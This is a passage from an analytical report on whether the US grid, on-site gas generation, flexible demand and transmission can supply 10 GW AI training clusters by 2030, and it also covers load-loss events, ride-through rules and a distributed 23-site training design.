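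Texas has the most new supply. S&P Global (2026) reported that ERCOT was set to add nearly 28 GW of capacity, of which 13.3 GW was solar. On a winter evening, when solar farms produce nothing, at most about 15 GW of this would be available. One cluster with its reserve would take 11.5 GW. The same publication forecasts data center demand in ERCOT of 4 GW in 2026 and perhaps 8 GW by 2030, so a single 10 GW cluster would exceed the entire 2030 forecast. Another outlook from S&P Global (2026) puts data center grid demand in Texas at 13.5 GW in 2026. ERCOT does not serve all of the state, but that can hardly account for a threefold difference, so the figures depend heavily on how data center demand is defined.

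Competition for the new supply will be strong. The consulting firm Ascend Analytics found that more than 80% of the new large loads seeking connection in Texas will lack matching generation by 2030 (Wilden, 2026, *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth*). The reasons include a shortage of gas turbines and the years it takes to develop and connect a power plant.

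PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, DC, has much less to spare. ReliabilityFirst, one of six regional bodies that work with NERC, lists 12 GW of confirmed capacity growth there. One cluster would use nearly all of it, and PJM expects summer peak demand to rise 36% in ten years. Developers have another 74 GW in PJM's queue, but many of those projects will fail. MISO, which runs the grid across much of the Midwest and part of the South, has only 3.6 GW of confirmed growth, less than a third of what one cluster requires.

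NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026) found that 13 of 23 North American regions face challenges meeting demand over the next ten years. PJM, MISO, ERCOT and parts of the Pacific Northwest are at high risk within five years, and PJM's reserves fall below its target from 2029.

In the worst case modeled by a study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator, PJM would run short of power on more than 13 days in a single year around 2030, according to DiGangi (2026), in *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues*. Planners usually aim for no more than one day in ten years, so this would be over a hundred times their limit. Operators can cut off some customers to protect the rest, so a shortage need not leave the whole region without electricity. Still, the result suggests that PJM would be a poor place to add several clusters that need uninterrupted power.

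Brooks and colleagues think NERC's assessment is too pessimistic. NERC compares future demand with plants that have signed connection agreements, and leaves out those still under study. It also leaves out power that regions import in emergencies without a firm contract. During Winter Storm Uri, MISO imported more than 13 GW and passed on 5 GW to a neighboring grid. Brooks and colleagues find that every region could meet its summer peak in 2030 if more plants connect, imports continue at past levels, transmission between regions expands and data centers grow more slowly. They concede that the extra transmission is unlikely to be ready by then.

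The outlook has also changed since NERC collected its data in July 2025. Utility Dive's *Trendline on Reliability* reports that MISO's outlook improved in 2026 as forecast plant additions outpaced demand growth. *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter* (Skinner, 2026) reports that NERC's latest winter assessment also found an improved supply outlook, although demand was rising in 21 of 23 regions. A better winter in 2026 reduces the immediate danger, but a 10 GW cluster would need surplus power for years.

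### What reforms could add

RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026), published in June, estimates that reforms could provide another 92 to 297 GW by 2030:

| Obstacle | What reforms would involve | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
| Slow permits | Planning energy sites on federal land, faster environmental reviews | 16–54 GW |
| Slow or costly connections | Sharing existing connections, easier replacement of old plants | 65–130 GW |
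| Underused transmission lines | Sensors, software and power-flow controls | 0–7 GW or more |
| Limits on backup and on-site power | New rules for generators and payments for reducing grid demand | 11–106 GW |

The total is the sum of the four rows, so its upper end requires every reform to succeed fully. The gains may also overlap, because one new plant could need both a faster permit and a faster connection. RAND warns that faster permits will achieve little while the queues remain slow.

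Part of this capacity would be enough to close the gaps in the balance above. One cluster would leave a shortfall of 11 GW, or 12% of RAND's low estimate of 92 GW. The shortfall would be 37% of that estimate for three clusters and 62% for five. Closing these gaps by 2030 depends on which reforms can produce working capacity in about four years.

The most promising way to add new plants is to make better use of existing grid connections. A solar farm uses its connection only when the sun shines, so a battery beside it can use the same connection in the evening. A new plant can also take over the connection of one that closes. Both arrangements avoid much of the wait for a new connection. Sharing helps less where the existing plant already runs at full power during peak demand, because the connection then has no spare capacity. Developers must also obtain batteries, transformers and other equipment.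 RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* identifies weaknesses in the supply of electrical equipment as an obstacle to meeting AI demand by 2030.

Permit reform will probably contribute less by 2030. A plant that gets its permit in 2028 has two years left for construction, and turbine makers already have long backlogs. Levitt and Giuffre expect 55 to 65 GW of new gas capacity on the grid between 2025 and 2030, about double what they expected before the data center boom. Most of the gas projects in PJM's fast-track program will start no earlier than 2029, and Levitt and Giuffre expect little effect from a similar effort in Texas before then.

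Improvements to transmission lines can be quick, but the gain is small. One method lets a line carry more power when cool or windy weather keeps it from overheating. The estimate for backup and on-site power has the widest range of the four because many backup generators already exist, but their contribution depends on pollution rules and on whether their owners agree to run them.

RAND's low estimates of the power available from reforms other than permit reform add up to 76 GW. Three clusters would need 45% of that, which seems possible if regulators change the connection rules early in 2027. Five would need 75%, which leaves little room for delay. These percentages assume that other data centers grow by only 20 GW. If they grew by 40 GW, one cluster would need 34 GW from reforms, as much as three need in the table.

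Keeping old plants open longer would require less construction. Delaying half of the scheduled retirements would provide 22 GW, enough for nearly two clusters with reserves, but would cause more pollution. Owners have already delayed or avoided more than 37 GW of coal retirements since the start of 2023, according to Levitt and Giuffre, partly by planning to convert plants to gas. The forecasts may therefore already include some of the plants that are easiest to keep open.

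Old power plant sites can also help supply large new loads. *Accelerating Large-Scale Grid Infrastructure Projects to Win the AI Race* (Arciniegas Rueda, Bain and colleagues, 2025) rates the Rockport power plant in Indiana as the most feasible single site for expanding supply by 2030 and estimates that it could provide 4.2 GW of firm capacity, a little over a third of what one cluster would require.

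## Can clusters generate their own power or switch off at peak times?

The main alternatives for a company that can't get enough power from the grid are to generate electricity on site or to agree to stop drawing from the grid in the few hours a year when supply is tightest. One 10 GW cluster could probably get enough generators by about 2030 if its owner outbid other buyers. Three clusters would need about as many gas turbines as GE Vernova and Siemens Energy, two of the three largest makers, together build in a year, and both have already sold most of what they will build before 2030. Cutting demand at peak times could make room for several clusters, but only if they could take nearly their whole load off the grid.

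### What electricity costs a cluster

In a December 2025 article, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, Epoch AI argued that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Electricity is a small part of a cluster's cost, so a developer can pay far more than the market price and still gain if it gets power sooner.

This is because a cluster's electricity costs much less than its chips and buildings. A cluster that draws 1 GW for a year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, which would cost about $0.6 billion at an assumed price of $70 each. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) puts the cost of OpenAI's Abilene campus, which has roughly 1 GW of facility power, at well over $40 billion. The table spreads $40 billion over five years, a typical working life for AI chips.

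| Cost of 1 GW for one year | At $70 per megawatt-hour | At three times that price |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $0.6 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Chips, buildings and other equipment | $8.0 billion | $8.0 billion |
| Total | $8.6 billion | $9.8 billion |
| Electricity's share | 7% | 19% |

Tripling the price of power raises the total cost by 14%. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025), a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that an AI cloud business earns $10–12 billion in revenue per gigawatt each year. That is about $210 million a week, so the extra $1.2 billion for power equals less than six weeks of revenue. Leaving finished chips without power for six months would lose $5–6 billion in revenue.

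Expensive power makes most sense as a temporary measure. At the low end of the revenue range, permanently paying triple the price for power would cut a developer's annual surplus from $1.4 billion to $0.2 billion. A developer who can postpone buying chips also has less reason to pay the high price, because a delay loses it only the profit from those months.

CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* focuses instead on "speed-to-power", or how soon a site can get electricity for its chips. This is compatible with Epoch AI's point about cost, because a developer willing to pay any reasonable price can still have to wait. In late 2025, data center developers in Texas were requesting tens of gigawatts of grid power a month, but barely more than 1 GW had won approval in the previous 12 months, according to Pandey and colleagues. Whether money can shorten the wait depends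 on what equipment is for sale.

### Equipment for on-site power

Most new on-site plants burn natural gas. Pandey and colleagues expect other sources, such as small nuclear reactors and geothermal wells, to add little power before about 2029. The prices and waiting times below are mostly theirs and date from December 2025, when both were rising.

| Equipment | Size of one unit | Wait for delivery | Installation | Cost per kilowatt |
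|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-duty turbines | Over 250 MW | Three years or more | About two years | Upward of $2,000 |
| Turbines based on jet engines | 30–60 MW | 18–36 months | 2–4 weeks | $1,700–2,000 |
| Industrial turbines | 5–50 MW | 12–36 months | Weeks for small units | $1,500–1,800 |
| Piston engines | 3–20 MW | 12–18 months | Up to 10 months for large units | $1,700–2,000 |
| Fuel cells | 0.3 MW | Depends mainly on one maker | Weeks | $3,000–4,000 |

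Heavy-duty turbines are the most efficient choice for a 10 GW site. In a *combined-cycle* plant, hot exhaust from the gas turbine boils water to drive a second turbine, which yields 50–80% more electricity from the same fuel. But the turbine cores weigh 300 to 500 tons and need special barges, rail cars and trailers to transport them. If a developer orders one now and receives it in 2030, the plant will probably not run until 2032. Only companies that already hold places in the production queue, or buy them from someone else, can rely on these machines by 2030.

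Smaller turbines and engines can be delivered sooner, but a 10 GW site would need about 450 turbines of 30 MW, including spares, or about 2,500 engines of 5 MW. If each engine needs minor servicing every 2,000 hours, crews would do about 11,000 services a year, or 30 a day. Turbines need servicing less often, but an overhaul can mean replacing the whole core.

Fuel cells turn natural gas into electricity without burning it, so they produce carbon dioxide but little other air pollution. Their main maker, Bloom Energy, aimed to make 2 GW of them a year by the end of 2026. A 10 GW cluster would take five years of that output, and the largest fuel cell plants running in late 2025 produced tens of megawatts. Owners must also replace the cells every five or six years.

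Solar panels with batteries avoid the turbine queue. Cipher's *Here are four fast solutions in the current ‘race’ for power* quotes Jigar Shah, who ran the US Energy Department's loan office, as saying that solar and storage are "the only way" to meet the country's goals for demand growth. Shah now advises green startups, so he has an interest in the answer. Neil Chatterjee, a former federal energy regulator under President Trump, agreed but thought some gas would also be needed.

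Land and construction would be bigger obstacles to running a 10 GW cluster on solar power than cost. At a sunny US site, panels produce about a quarter of their rated output on average, so 10 GW of steady power requires about 40 GW of panels, close to what the whole country has recently installed in a year. They would cover roughly 375 square miles, more than New York City. Storing enough power for 16 hours without useful sunlight would take 160 gigawatt-hours of batteries. At assumed prices of $1 per watt for panels and $200 per kilowatt-hour for batteries, the system would cost $72 billion. With 8% interest over 20 years, this comes to about $0.7 billion per GW-year, only a little more than the grid price in the first table. The site would still need backup power for cloudy weeks.

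### Colossus 2 and gas as a bridge to the grid

On-site gas can power a site of about 1 GW quickly, as SpaceX's Colossus 2 shows. The AI company xAI, which built it, had already started the first Colossus on portable turbines and truck-mounted engines. Many of these were 16 MW turbines that ordinary trucks could carry and crews could install in weeks. xAI avoided the manufacturers' queues by renting them from Solaris Energy Infrastructure.

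For Colossus 2, xAI chose a location on the border between Tennessee and Mississippi, which let it seek a power plant permit in either state. Tennessee could not approve one in time, so xAI put the plant in Mississippi. By December 2025 it had more than 500 MW of turbines near its Memphis data centers and had ordered another 1.9 GW from the South Korean manufacturer Doosan Enerbility. It planned to connect to the grid later and keep the turbines as backup.

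This arrangement, known as *bridge power*, lets the data center start earning money sooner, and the turbines can later take the place of diesel generators that the site would otherwise buy. It also suits training, because large training runs already cope with frequent chip failures and can tolerate an occasional power cut. OpenAI's Abilene campus has a similar plant, with ten turbines and 360 MW of nameplate capacity.

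Repeating this at 10 GW would be much harder. It would take 625 of the 16 MW turbines, not counting spares. Solar Turbines, the Caterpillar subsidiary that makes them, produced about 0.6 GW of turbines a year between 2020 and 2024, with a peak of 1.2 GW in 2022. Caterpillar plans to raise its turbine output to 2.5 times the 2024 level by 2030, but one cluster would still use several years of production. xAI also benefited from renting before its competitors began looking for the same machines.

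### Spare units, fuel and permits

The US grid supplies power 99.93% of the time, which means about six hours of outages a year. A site with its own plant needs spare generators to match that. Pandey and colleagues describe a fleet of nine 30 MW turbines for a 200 MW data center. Seven run, one starts if another fails, and one can be offline for maintenance. In a hot climate, where turbines produce less, the site might need ten or eleven.

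Large fleets of small machines need proportionally fewer spares because each failure removes a smaller share of the total power. In Shackelford County, Texas, the power company VoltaGrid is supplying 2.3 GW of engines for 1.4 GW of IT power. Most of the difference covers cooling on hot days, and Pandey and colleagues attribute only 10–17% to spares. At that rate, 10 GW of facility power would require 11 to 12 GW of engines, less than the 13 to 17 GW implied by the IEA's estimate.

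An isolated plant must also cope with rapid changes in demand. Chips in a training run pause and restart together, so a site's power draw can change by many megawatts in less than a second. On a large grid, thousands of other generators help absorb the change. Off-grid sites instead use batteries, flywheels or spinning machines called synchronous condensers. xAI uses Tesla's Megapack batteries.

Gas power is affordable even with spare turbines. Supplying 1 GW with 1.35 GW of turbines at $2,000 per kilowatt costs $2.7 billion, or $0.54 billion a year when spread over five years. Small turbines without a steam stage burn about 10,000 British thermal units (BTU) of gas per kilowatt-hour, which adds $0.35 billion a year at an assumed $4 per million BTU. The total is about $0.9 billion a year before maintenance and interest. That is 50% more than grid power, but it raises the cluster's annual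 cost by only about 3%.

Getting the gas to one place is harder than paying for it. A 10 GW cluster would burn about 1.6 billion cubic feet a day in combined-cycle plants, or 2.4 billion in less efficient small turbines. For comparison, the Mountain Valley Pipeline through West Virginia and Virginia can carry 2 billion. Three clusters would use roughly 4–7% of US gas production. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* concludes that the country is technically able to expand gas production and pipelines enough for AI, and that the main obstacles are institutional and regulatory. Those obstacles could still delay a developer trying to finish by 2030, since a new pipeline can spend years in permitting and court. A site that depends on one pipeline also risks losing all its power if a winter storm interrupts the supply.

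Air permits can take a year or more, even in Texas, where approval is relatively fast. Pandey and colleagues say permitting has already delayed one of the gigawatt-scale Stargate sites. A plant with 13 GW of turbines would have nearly twice the capacity of any existing US power plant and would concentrate its pollution in one area. Several smaller plants would be easier to permit, but they would not put 10 GW on a single campus.

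### The queues for turbines and transformers

RMI, a US energy research group, found in *Gas Turbine Supply Constraints Threaten Grid Reliability* that GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power serve more than 75% of gas projects under construction. In July 2026, GE Vernova (2026) reported 116 GW of turbine orders and reservations and expected at least 125 GW by the end of the year. It was on track to produce turbines at a rate of 20 GW a year in the third quarter and planned to reach 24 GW a year in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. Even with that growth, the 116 GW would occupy its factories until about the start of 2031. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reported that the company was taking reservations for 2031.

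Siemens Energy's gas turbine backlog was close to 70 GW in August, and buyers faced waits of three years or more (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). Pandey and colleagues put the company's manufacturing capacity at about 20 GW a year, rising above 30 GW between 2028 and 2030.

The IEA's lower figure for spare capacity implies 13 GW of generators per cluster, or 39 GW for three:

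| Turbine supply | GW a year | Time needed to supply three clusters |
|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova, 2026 | 20 | 2 years |
| GE Vernova and Siemens Energy, now | About 40 | 1 year |
| GE Vernova and Siemens Energy, plans for 2030 | About 60 | 8 months |
| All turbines going to the US, 2025 estimate | About 10 | 4 years |

Spread over the four years from 2027 to 2030, three clusters would take about a quarter of the two companies' present output, or about a third at the IEA's higher figure of 17 GW per cluster. The last row comes from *Supply chain bottlenecks threaten US data centre power ambitions*, by the consulting firm Wood Mackenzie, and may be more relevant because makers also have customers in other countries. Wood Mackenzie counted 64 GW of gas capacity that 14 US utilities had already committed to build, which is more than six years of the US allocation.

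This competition limits what buyers can gain by paying more. One rich buyer can buy another customer's place in the queue. If several do so, utilities get their turbines later, and some of the grid capacity in RAND's 82 GW estimate arrives after 2030. RAND's total already includes 49 GW behind the meter, so an on-site plant adds to the national supply only if that figure excludes it.

Higher prices should eventually lead to more turbine factories, but manufacturers are cautious. GE shipped more than 60 GW of turbines in 2001, three times its present rate, and then orders collapsed. In the West, four suppliers make most turbine blades and vanes, which must withstand extreme heat, and they also supply jet engine makers. Some of the alloys in these parts contain yttrium, and China controls yttrium exports. New producers will help a little. Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company, plans to build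 3.2 GW of turbines in total between 2027 and 2029, but it was still testing its design in late 2025 and had already sold 1.2 GW to Crusoe.

Demand for turbines may be easing at GE Vernova, whose chief executive told investors on October 28 that orders and reservations had slowed (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer*). Two weeks later, Siemens Energy was still taking orders at a record pace, and its backlog for all products had reached €164 billion (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*). Even if new orders slow, few turbines would become available before 2030 unless buyers cancelled existing orders.

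On-site generation does not avoid the shortage of transformers, which change the voltage between generators, power lines and buildings. The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* puts the average US wait at about 128 weeks, and three to five years for the largest units, compared with 24 to 30 months before the boom. At the average wait, a transformer ordered in December 2026 would arrive in about May 2029. Some suppliers of switchgear, which isolates electrical faults, are almost sold out through 2028. The supply weaknesses described in RAND's June 2026 report affect on-site and temporary power projects as well as grid-connected ones. Siemens Energy plans to expand transformer production by 50% by 2030, which will help later orders more than earlier ones.

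### Leaving the grid at peak times

Grids have spare capacity for most of the year because utilities build them for peak demand. A *flexible load* uses that spare capacity and cuts its draw when other demand is high. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* points out that utilities still plan for the worst case when they study a new connection, even though a data center does not have to run at full power then.

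Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated the potential in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025). They took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid areas that cover about 95% of US peak demand. To each hour they added a constant new load. Whenever the total exceeded the area's past peak for the season, they assumed that the new load would cut back by the excess:

cut = existing demand + new load − seasonal peak

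If a grid has a peak of 100 GW and a new load of 10 GW, the load can run in full until other demand reaches 90 GW. At 95 GW it must cut its draw by half, and at 100 GW it must stop drawing altogether. The researchers increased the new load until the cuts reached a chosen share of its maximum annual electricity use:

| Share of annual use cut | Equivalent time fully off | New load the grids could support |
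|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 22 hours | 76 GW |
| 0.5% | 44 hours | 98 GW |
| 1% | 88 hours | 126 GW |

Most cuts would be partial, so the equivalent of 22 hours of full shutdown would be spread over about 85 hours a year. On paper, 76 GW is enough for five 10 GW clusters and the 20 GW of other data centers assumed in the earlier balance, if new plants cover the growth in other demand.

The study did not model transmission. A region can have plenty of spare generation while the lines to a particular site are full, and 10 GW at one site would strain those lines more than the same load spread across a state. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, therefore overstates the study's findings when it cites them as showing that roughly 100 GW could connect with no new delivery infrastructure. The spare capacity is also scattered across regions. At the 0.5% level, Norris and colleagues found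 room for 18 GW in PJM, 15 GW in MISO, and 10 GW each in ERCOT and the Southwest Power Pool, which serves the central plains. No other area had room for a full cluster. Their data end in 2024, and plant closures and growth in demand since then have used up some of this capacity.

Tests in working data centers have been encouraging but small. In Phoenix in 2025, the startup Emerald AI worked with Oracle, Nvidia and the local utility to cut the power use of 256 GPUs by 25% for three hours during a period of high demand. Its software slowed or paused jobs that could wait and protected urgent ones. In 2024, Google reduced its AI computing during three grid events in Nebraska. A 10 GW cluster would have millions of GPUs. More importantly, a 25% cut would not be enough in the hour when the grid has the least spare capacity, when the Duke method requires the new load to leave the grid completely.

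A cluster could meet that requirement without shutting down by using batteries or turbines left over from the bridge period. The average cutback in the 76 GW case lasts less than two hours. Four hours of batteries for 10 GW would cost about $8 billion at $200 per kilowatt-hour, or 2% of the $400 billion cost of the chips and buildings at $40 billion per gigawatt. Batteries alone would not last through a long cold spell, so the site would then have to run generators or stop work.

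Switching off for short periods would cost far less than an earlier grid connection would be worth, although critics object that idle chips are too expensive. At $11 billion a year per gigawatt, computing earns about $1,250 for each megawatt-hour it uses. That is around 18 times the assumed price of electricity, so no owner would switch off just to save on an ordinary power bill. But 22 hours a year without power would cost only about $28 million per gigawatt, and 88 hours about $110 million, while connecting six months earlier would be worth $5–6 billion. A day's pause would add 1% to a 100-day training run.

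The objection is stronger if a developer gets nothing in return for cutting its power use, or if the hours of cuts have no limit. The 22 hours is an average over past weather, and a severe winter could require many more. Companies are therefore likely to want a contract that limits the cuts and guarantees an earlier connection, but some governments have begun to require cuts by law.

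## Can 10 gigawatts be delivered to one place, or must a cluster be spread out?

Delivering 10 GW to one place would take several of the largest transmission lines in the United States, and a fault that made the whole site disconnect at once could destabilize the surrounding grid. A developer can avoid much of this by spreading the cluster over several sites linked by optical fiber. Epoch AI calculated that even a single training run could use 23 sites and take at most 5% longer.

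### Transmission to a single site

A 10 GW cluster at one site would have to receive its power through a few lines and substations, whereas the same demand spread across the country would add a little to the flow on thousands of lines. The highest-capacity US corridors, which have two 765-kilovolt circuits, carry 6–7 GW over long distances, according to Epoch AI. A 10 GW site would need two of these corridors to run at full power, and a third to stay at full power if one failed. Lines can carry more over short distances, and a site that generates some of its own power needs less from outside. But a site supplied by the grid would have to draw on at least two of the largest US power plants.

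China, India and the European Union have built high-voltage direct-current lines, some of which carry more than 10 GW. One of these could supply a whole cluster, but the site would still need a second route or its own backup in case the line failed.

Northern Virginia has one of the world's densest concentrations of data centers. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) lists maximum loads of 4.2 GW for the data centers in Loudoun County and 2.2 GW for those in Prince William County. A 10 GW cluster would draw more than 1.5 times as much as both counties' data centers combined. Its load would equal 40% of the record peak demand in the whole zone of Dominion, the local utility.

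Requests to connect single sites have been growing toward 10 GW. In 2022 the largest project seeking a connection in Texas was 1 GW, and by late 2024 requests for 2 to 4 GW were common, according to ERCOT's *ROS Report* (2024). John Ketchum, chief executive of the utility NextEra, said in 2024 that some sites could readily take 1 GW but 5 GW would "take some work". Utilities hesitate to build expensive lines for one customer that might go bankrupt or need less power than it expected, because they can more easily find a new customer for 500 MW than for 10 GW.

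### Why a sudden drop in demand is dangerous

A grid has to match generation to demand at every moment. In North America the current alternates 60 times a second, or 60 hertz (Hz), and large spinning generators turn in step with it. If a big customer suddenly disconnects, the turbines briefly put more power into the generators than the grid takes out, so the generators speed up and the frequency rises. Voltage also rises, because less power is flowing through the lines. ERCOT's *New Ride-through Requirements for Large Computational Facilities* (2026) explains that these swings can make more equipment disconnect, which can turn a routine disturbance into a wider outage.

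Data centers are unusually likely to cause such drops. A short circuit on a power line lowers the voltage nearby for a few hundredths of a second, until switches isolate it. Most equipment keeps running, which engineers call *riding through* the fault. Data centers instead protect their computers by switching to batteries, flywheels or diesel generators, and many in the same area can switch at once.

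This happened in northern Virginia on July 10, 2024, when a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Automatic switches tried three times at each end to restore the line, which produced six faults in 82 seconds. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* found that each fault cut the local voltage to 25–40% of normal for at most 66 milliseconds. Some data centers had controls that count voltage dips and switch to backup power after a set number, typically three in a minute. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. Of the roughly 1,500 MW of load lost in total, about 1,260 MW left the grid at that moment and stayed off for hours.

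The frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz, too small a rise to cause concern, and operators brought the voltage down by switching off equipment that supports it. But grid planners, who had prepared for the sudden loss of large power plants, had not expected to lose so much demand at once.

A much larger drop followed on July 22, 2026, after a wire pulled loose on another Virginia line. PJM, citing Dominion's figures, reported that data centers using 2,970 MW switched to backup power, which raised the voltage and caused another 1,099 MW of demand to disconnect. PJM puts the overall loss at about 3,800 MW. PJM restored the balance between supply and demand in nine minutes, while NERC's standards allow 30. In August PJM reported no significant effects on reliability, but in November, when it asked federal regulators to approve new rules, PJM (2026) described such events as serious threats.

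The same loss does more harm on a smaller grid. In December 2022, long voltage dips in West Texas caused hundreds of customers, many of them oil and gas facilities, to reduce their demand by 1,560 MW. Gravois (2025), in *ERCOT Large Load Loss/Reduction Events 2020-2024*, reports that the frequency reached 60.235 Hz:

| Event | Demand lost | Peak frequency | Rise per GW lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Texas, December 2022 | 1,560 MW | 60.235 Hz | 0.15 Hz |
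| Virginia, July 2024 | 1,500 MW | 60.047 Hz | 0.03 Hz |
| Virginia, July 2026 | 3,800 MW | 60.092 Hz | 0.02 Hz |

Virginia belongs to a grid that covers most of the eastern United States, while ERCOT, the Texas grid, is largely separate from its neighbors. If frequency rose in proportion to the demand lost, losing 10 GW of demand would push the eastern grid to about 60.2 or 60.3 Hz and the Texas grid to about 61.5 Hz. The actual rise could be larger, because there are limits to how far and how fast generators can reduce their output.

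### How much load a grid can lose

ERCOT calculates that the Texas grid's frequency may become unstable if more than 3,200 MW of demand disconnects at once (Huang 2026, *PGRR 122 Reliability Performance Criteria for Loss of Load*). A 10 GW site there would therefore have to keep at least 68% of its load connected through any single fault, even if no other customer disconnected.

The limit depends on grid conditions. In 2025 ERCOT used a threshold of 2,600 MW. ERCOT's *FAQ* (2025) describes an original analysis based on conditions at 2:47 a.m. on March 12, 2024, when power plants had little room to reduce output. This was the most restrictive moment ERCOT had found in its records. The grid could probably survive a larger loss of load on most days, but a fault can occur at any time.

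Texas already has four groups of data centers that could exceed the limit, according to *Final Ad Hoc Interim Voltage Ride-Through Assessment for Large Loads* (Cheng, 2026). Each could drop 5.4 to 6.0 GW of load after one fault if its members used all the power ERCOT has approved, though none yet draws more than 3.2 GW. The risk depends on how much sensitive load one fault can affect, whoever owns it. Dividing a cluster would therefore reduce the risk greatly if the sites were in distant regions, but only slightly if they were in neighboring counties.

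For projects that submitted their studies after May 2025, ERCOT also prohibits designs in which a single fault could cut off more than 1,000 MW of a new site's load by disconnecting the lines that supply it. A 10 GW site would need at least ten separately supplied blocks, or enough spare lines to keep larger blocks running. A broader planning rule, still pending in late 2026, would limit all load losses from one fault. ERCOT (2024) first proposed a limit of 1,000 MW, and ERCOT's June 2026 version would raise it to 3,200 MW. If a group of customers exceeded the limit, planners could add transmission equipment, approve less load or order cuts during operation. Huang found that extra transmission would not solve the problem in most of the cases ERCOT tested.

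### Rules for staying connected

The more direct remedy is to make data centers stay connected through ordinary faults. Texas rules that took effect on August 1, 2026 require this of new sites. *Large Electronic Load Ride-Through Requirements* (Gravois, 2026) presents a February draft under which a site must stay connected for at least a quarter of a second when voltage falls to 20–50% of normal. The site must also return to 90% of its earlier power draw within two seconds of the voltage recovering, and it may not disconnect just because the voltage has dipped several times. Data centers that followed these rules would have stayed on the grid through all six of Virginia's faults in 2024.

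Most existing Texas data centers are exempt, although ERCOT may ask them to use less power when they pose a risk. Utility Dive reports that the Texas Blockchain Council, which represents cryptocurrency companies, objected that dedicated batteries would cost more than $1.6 million per megawatt and be uneconomical for most operations. At that price, batteries for a 10 GW cluster would cost $16 billion, or 4% of the $400 billion that its chips and buildings might cost. An AI developer could afford this more easily than a cryptocurrency miner. Many sites would also need only different settings or power supplies rather than batteries.

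NERC's guidance covers the whole country but is still mostly voluntary. In May 2026 it issued *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, an alert with seven "essential actions" for grid companies. They should, among other things:

- collect data on how each data center responds to faults, including the settings of its backup power
- calculate how much load one fault could remove
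- test new sites at full load and at no load, and where possible with voltage 10% above and below normal
- install recorders and set up direct communication with the sites' operators

NERC issued the alert after a survey found that most grid companies lacked adequate procedures for these loads. The companies had to report their progress by August 3 but face no penalty for ignoring the advice.

Binding reliability rules for large computing sites are on the way. NERC's first standards passed their final industry ballot in October, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). They would apply to sites of 50 MW or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM each sent proposals to federal regulators in November. NERC's first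 standards cover data and connection requirements, and PJM expects national minimums for riding through faults to follow in 2027. PJM wants its own minimums to apply from January 16, 2027, with a year for existing sites to comply. A 10 GW site that opened around 2030 would almost certainly have to meet such rules, so its designers would need to plan for them from the start.

### Power swings during training

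Training also makes a site's power demand swing, because the chips pause together to combine results, save a copy of the model or restart after a failure. Epoch AI says large clusters can cause fluctuations of hundreds of megawatts. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports "significant oscillations that occur in seconds", too fast for human operators to correct.

At 10 GW, the swings could exceed the output of a large power plant. If the GPUs, which use about 40% of the power, halved their draw during each exchange of results, a 10 GW site's demand would drop by 2 GW and recover about every five seconds. The halving is an illustration, since the actual drop depends on the chips and on how much calculation continues during the exchange.

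Batteries or capacitors can smooth these dips by charging when the chips use less power and discharging when they use more. This requires little storage. Absorbing 2 GW for 0.22 seconds, the length of one exchange in Epoch AI's design, takes about 120 kilowatt-hours, roughly the capacity of two electric car batteries. Handling 2 GW of power and responding within milliseconds is the difficult part.

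Software can also reduce the swings by making groups of chips pause at different times, limiting how fast their power rises, or giving waiting chips meaningless calculations that keep their draw steady. Filling the 2 GW dips with these calculations would waste an average of almost 90 MW, or a little under 1% of the site's electricity. After a crash, software can use the same method to lower the site's demand over minutes instead of all at once.

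Repeated swings are especially hard on a power plant next to the cluster. ERCOT explained in its 2025 answers that transmission lines weaken some oscillations with distance, so a generator beside the source receives them at full strength. Companies that build on-site generation therefore have their own reasons to smooth the load. Spreading a training run among distant sites reduces the local strain, but the sites still pause at the same time. If they are all on the eastern grid, its frequency responds to their combined swing.

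### Epoch AI's 23-site design

In October 2025 Epoch AI worked out how to split a 10 GW training job across many sites. It chose 23 gas plants between Illinois, Pennsylvania and Georgia, each with roughly 300 to 800 MW of unused capacity, and imagined a data center next to each. A 4,800 km ring of fiber would link the data centers. Each would hold a full copy of the model and process part of each batch of data, in proportion to its computing power. After each batch, the sites would send their proposed changes to the model, called *gradients*, around the ring in both directions until every site had the combined result.

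The example model has 72 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and is trained on 2,000 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. If each batch contains 1.1 billion tokens, a 100-day run allows about 4.8 seconds for the calculations on each batch.

Each parameter's gradient takes 16 bits, so the full set is about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million billion bits). Epoch AI assumed links of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. Light in fiber takes 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer. One exchange therefore takes:

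1.15 petabits ÷ 6 petabits per second + 4,800 km × 5 microseconds per km = 0.19 + 0.02 ≈ 0.22 seconds

That adds 4.5% to each round, or four and a half days to the 100-day run. The real delay could be shorter, because Epoch AI assumed that the chips stop calculating during the exchange, but in practice they can do some of their calculations while it happens.

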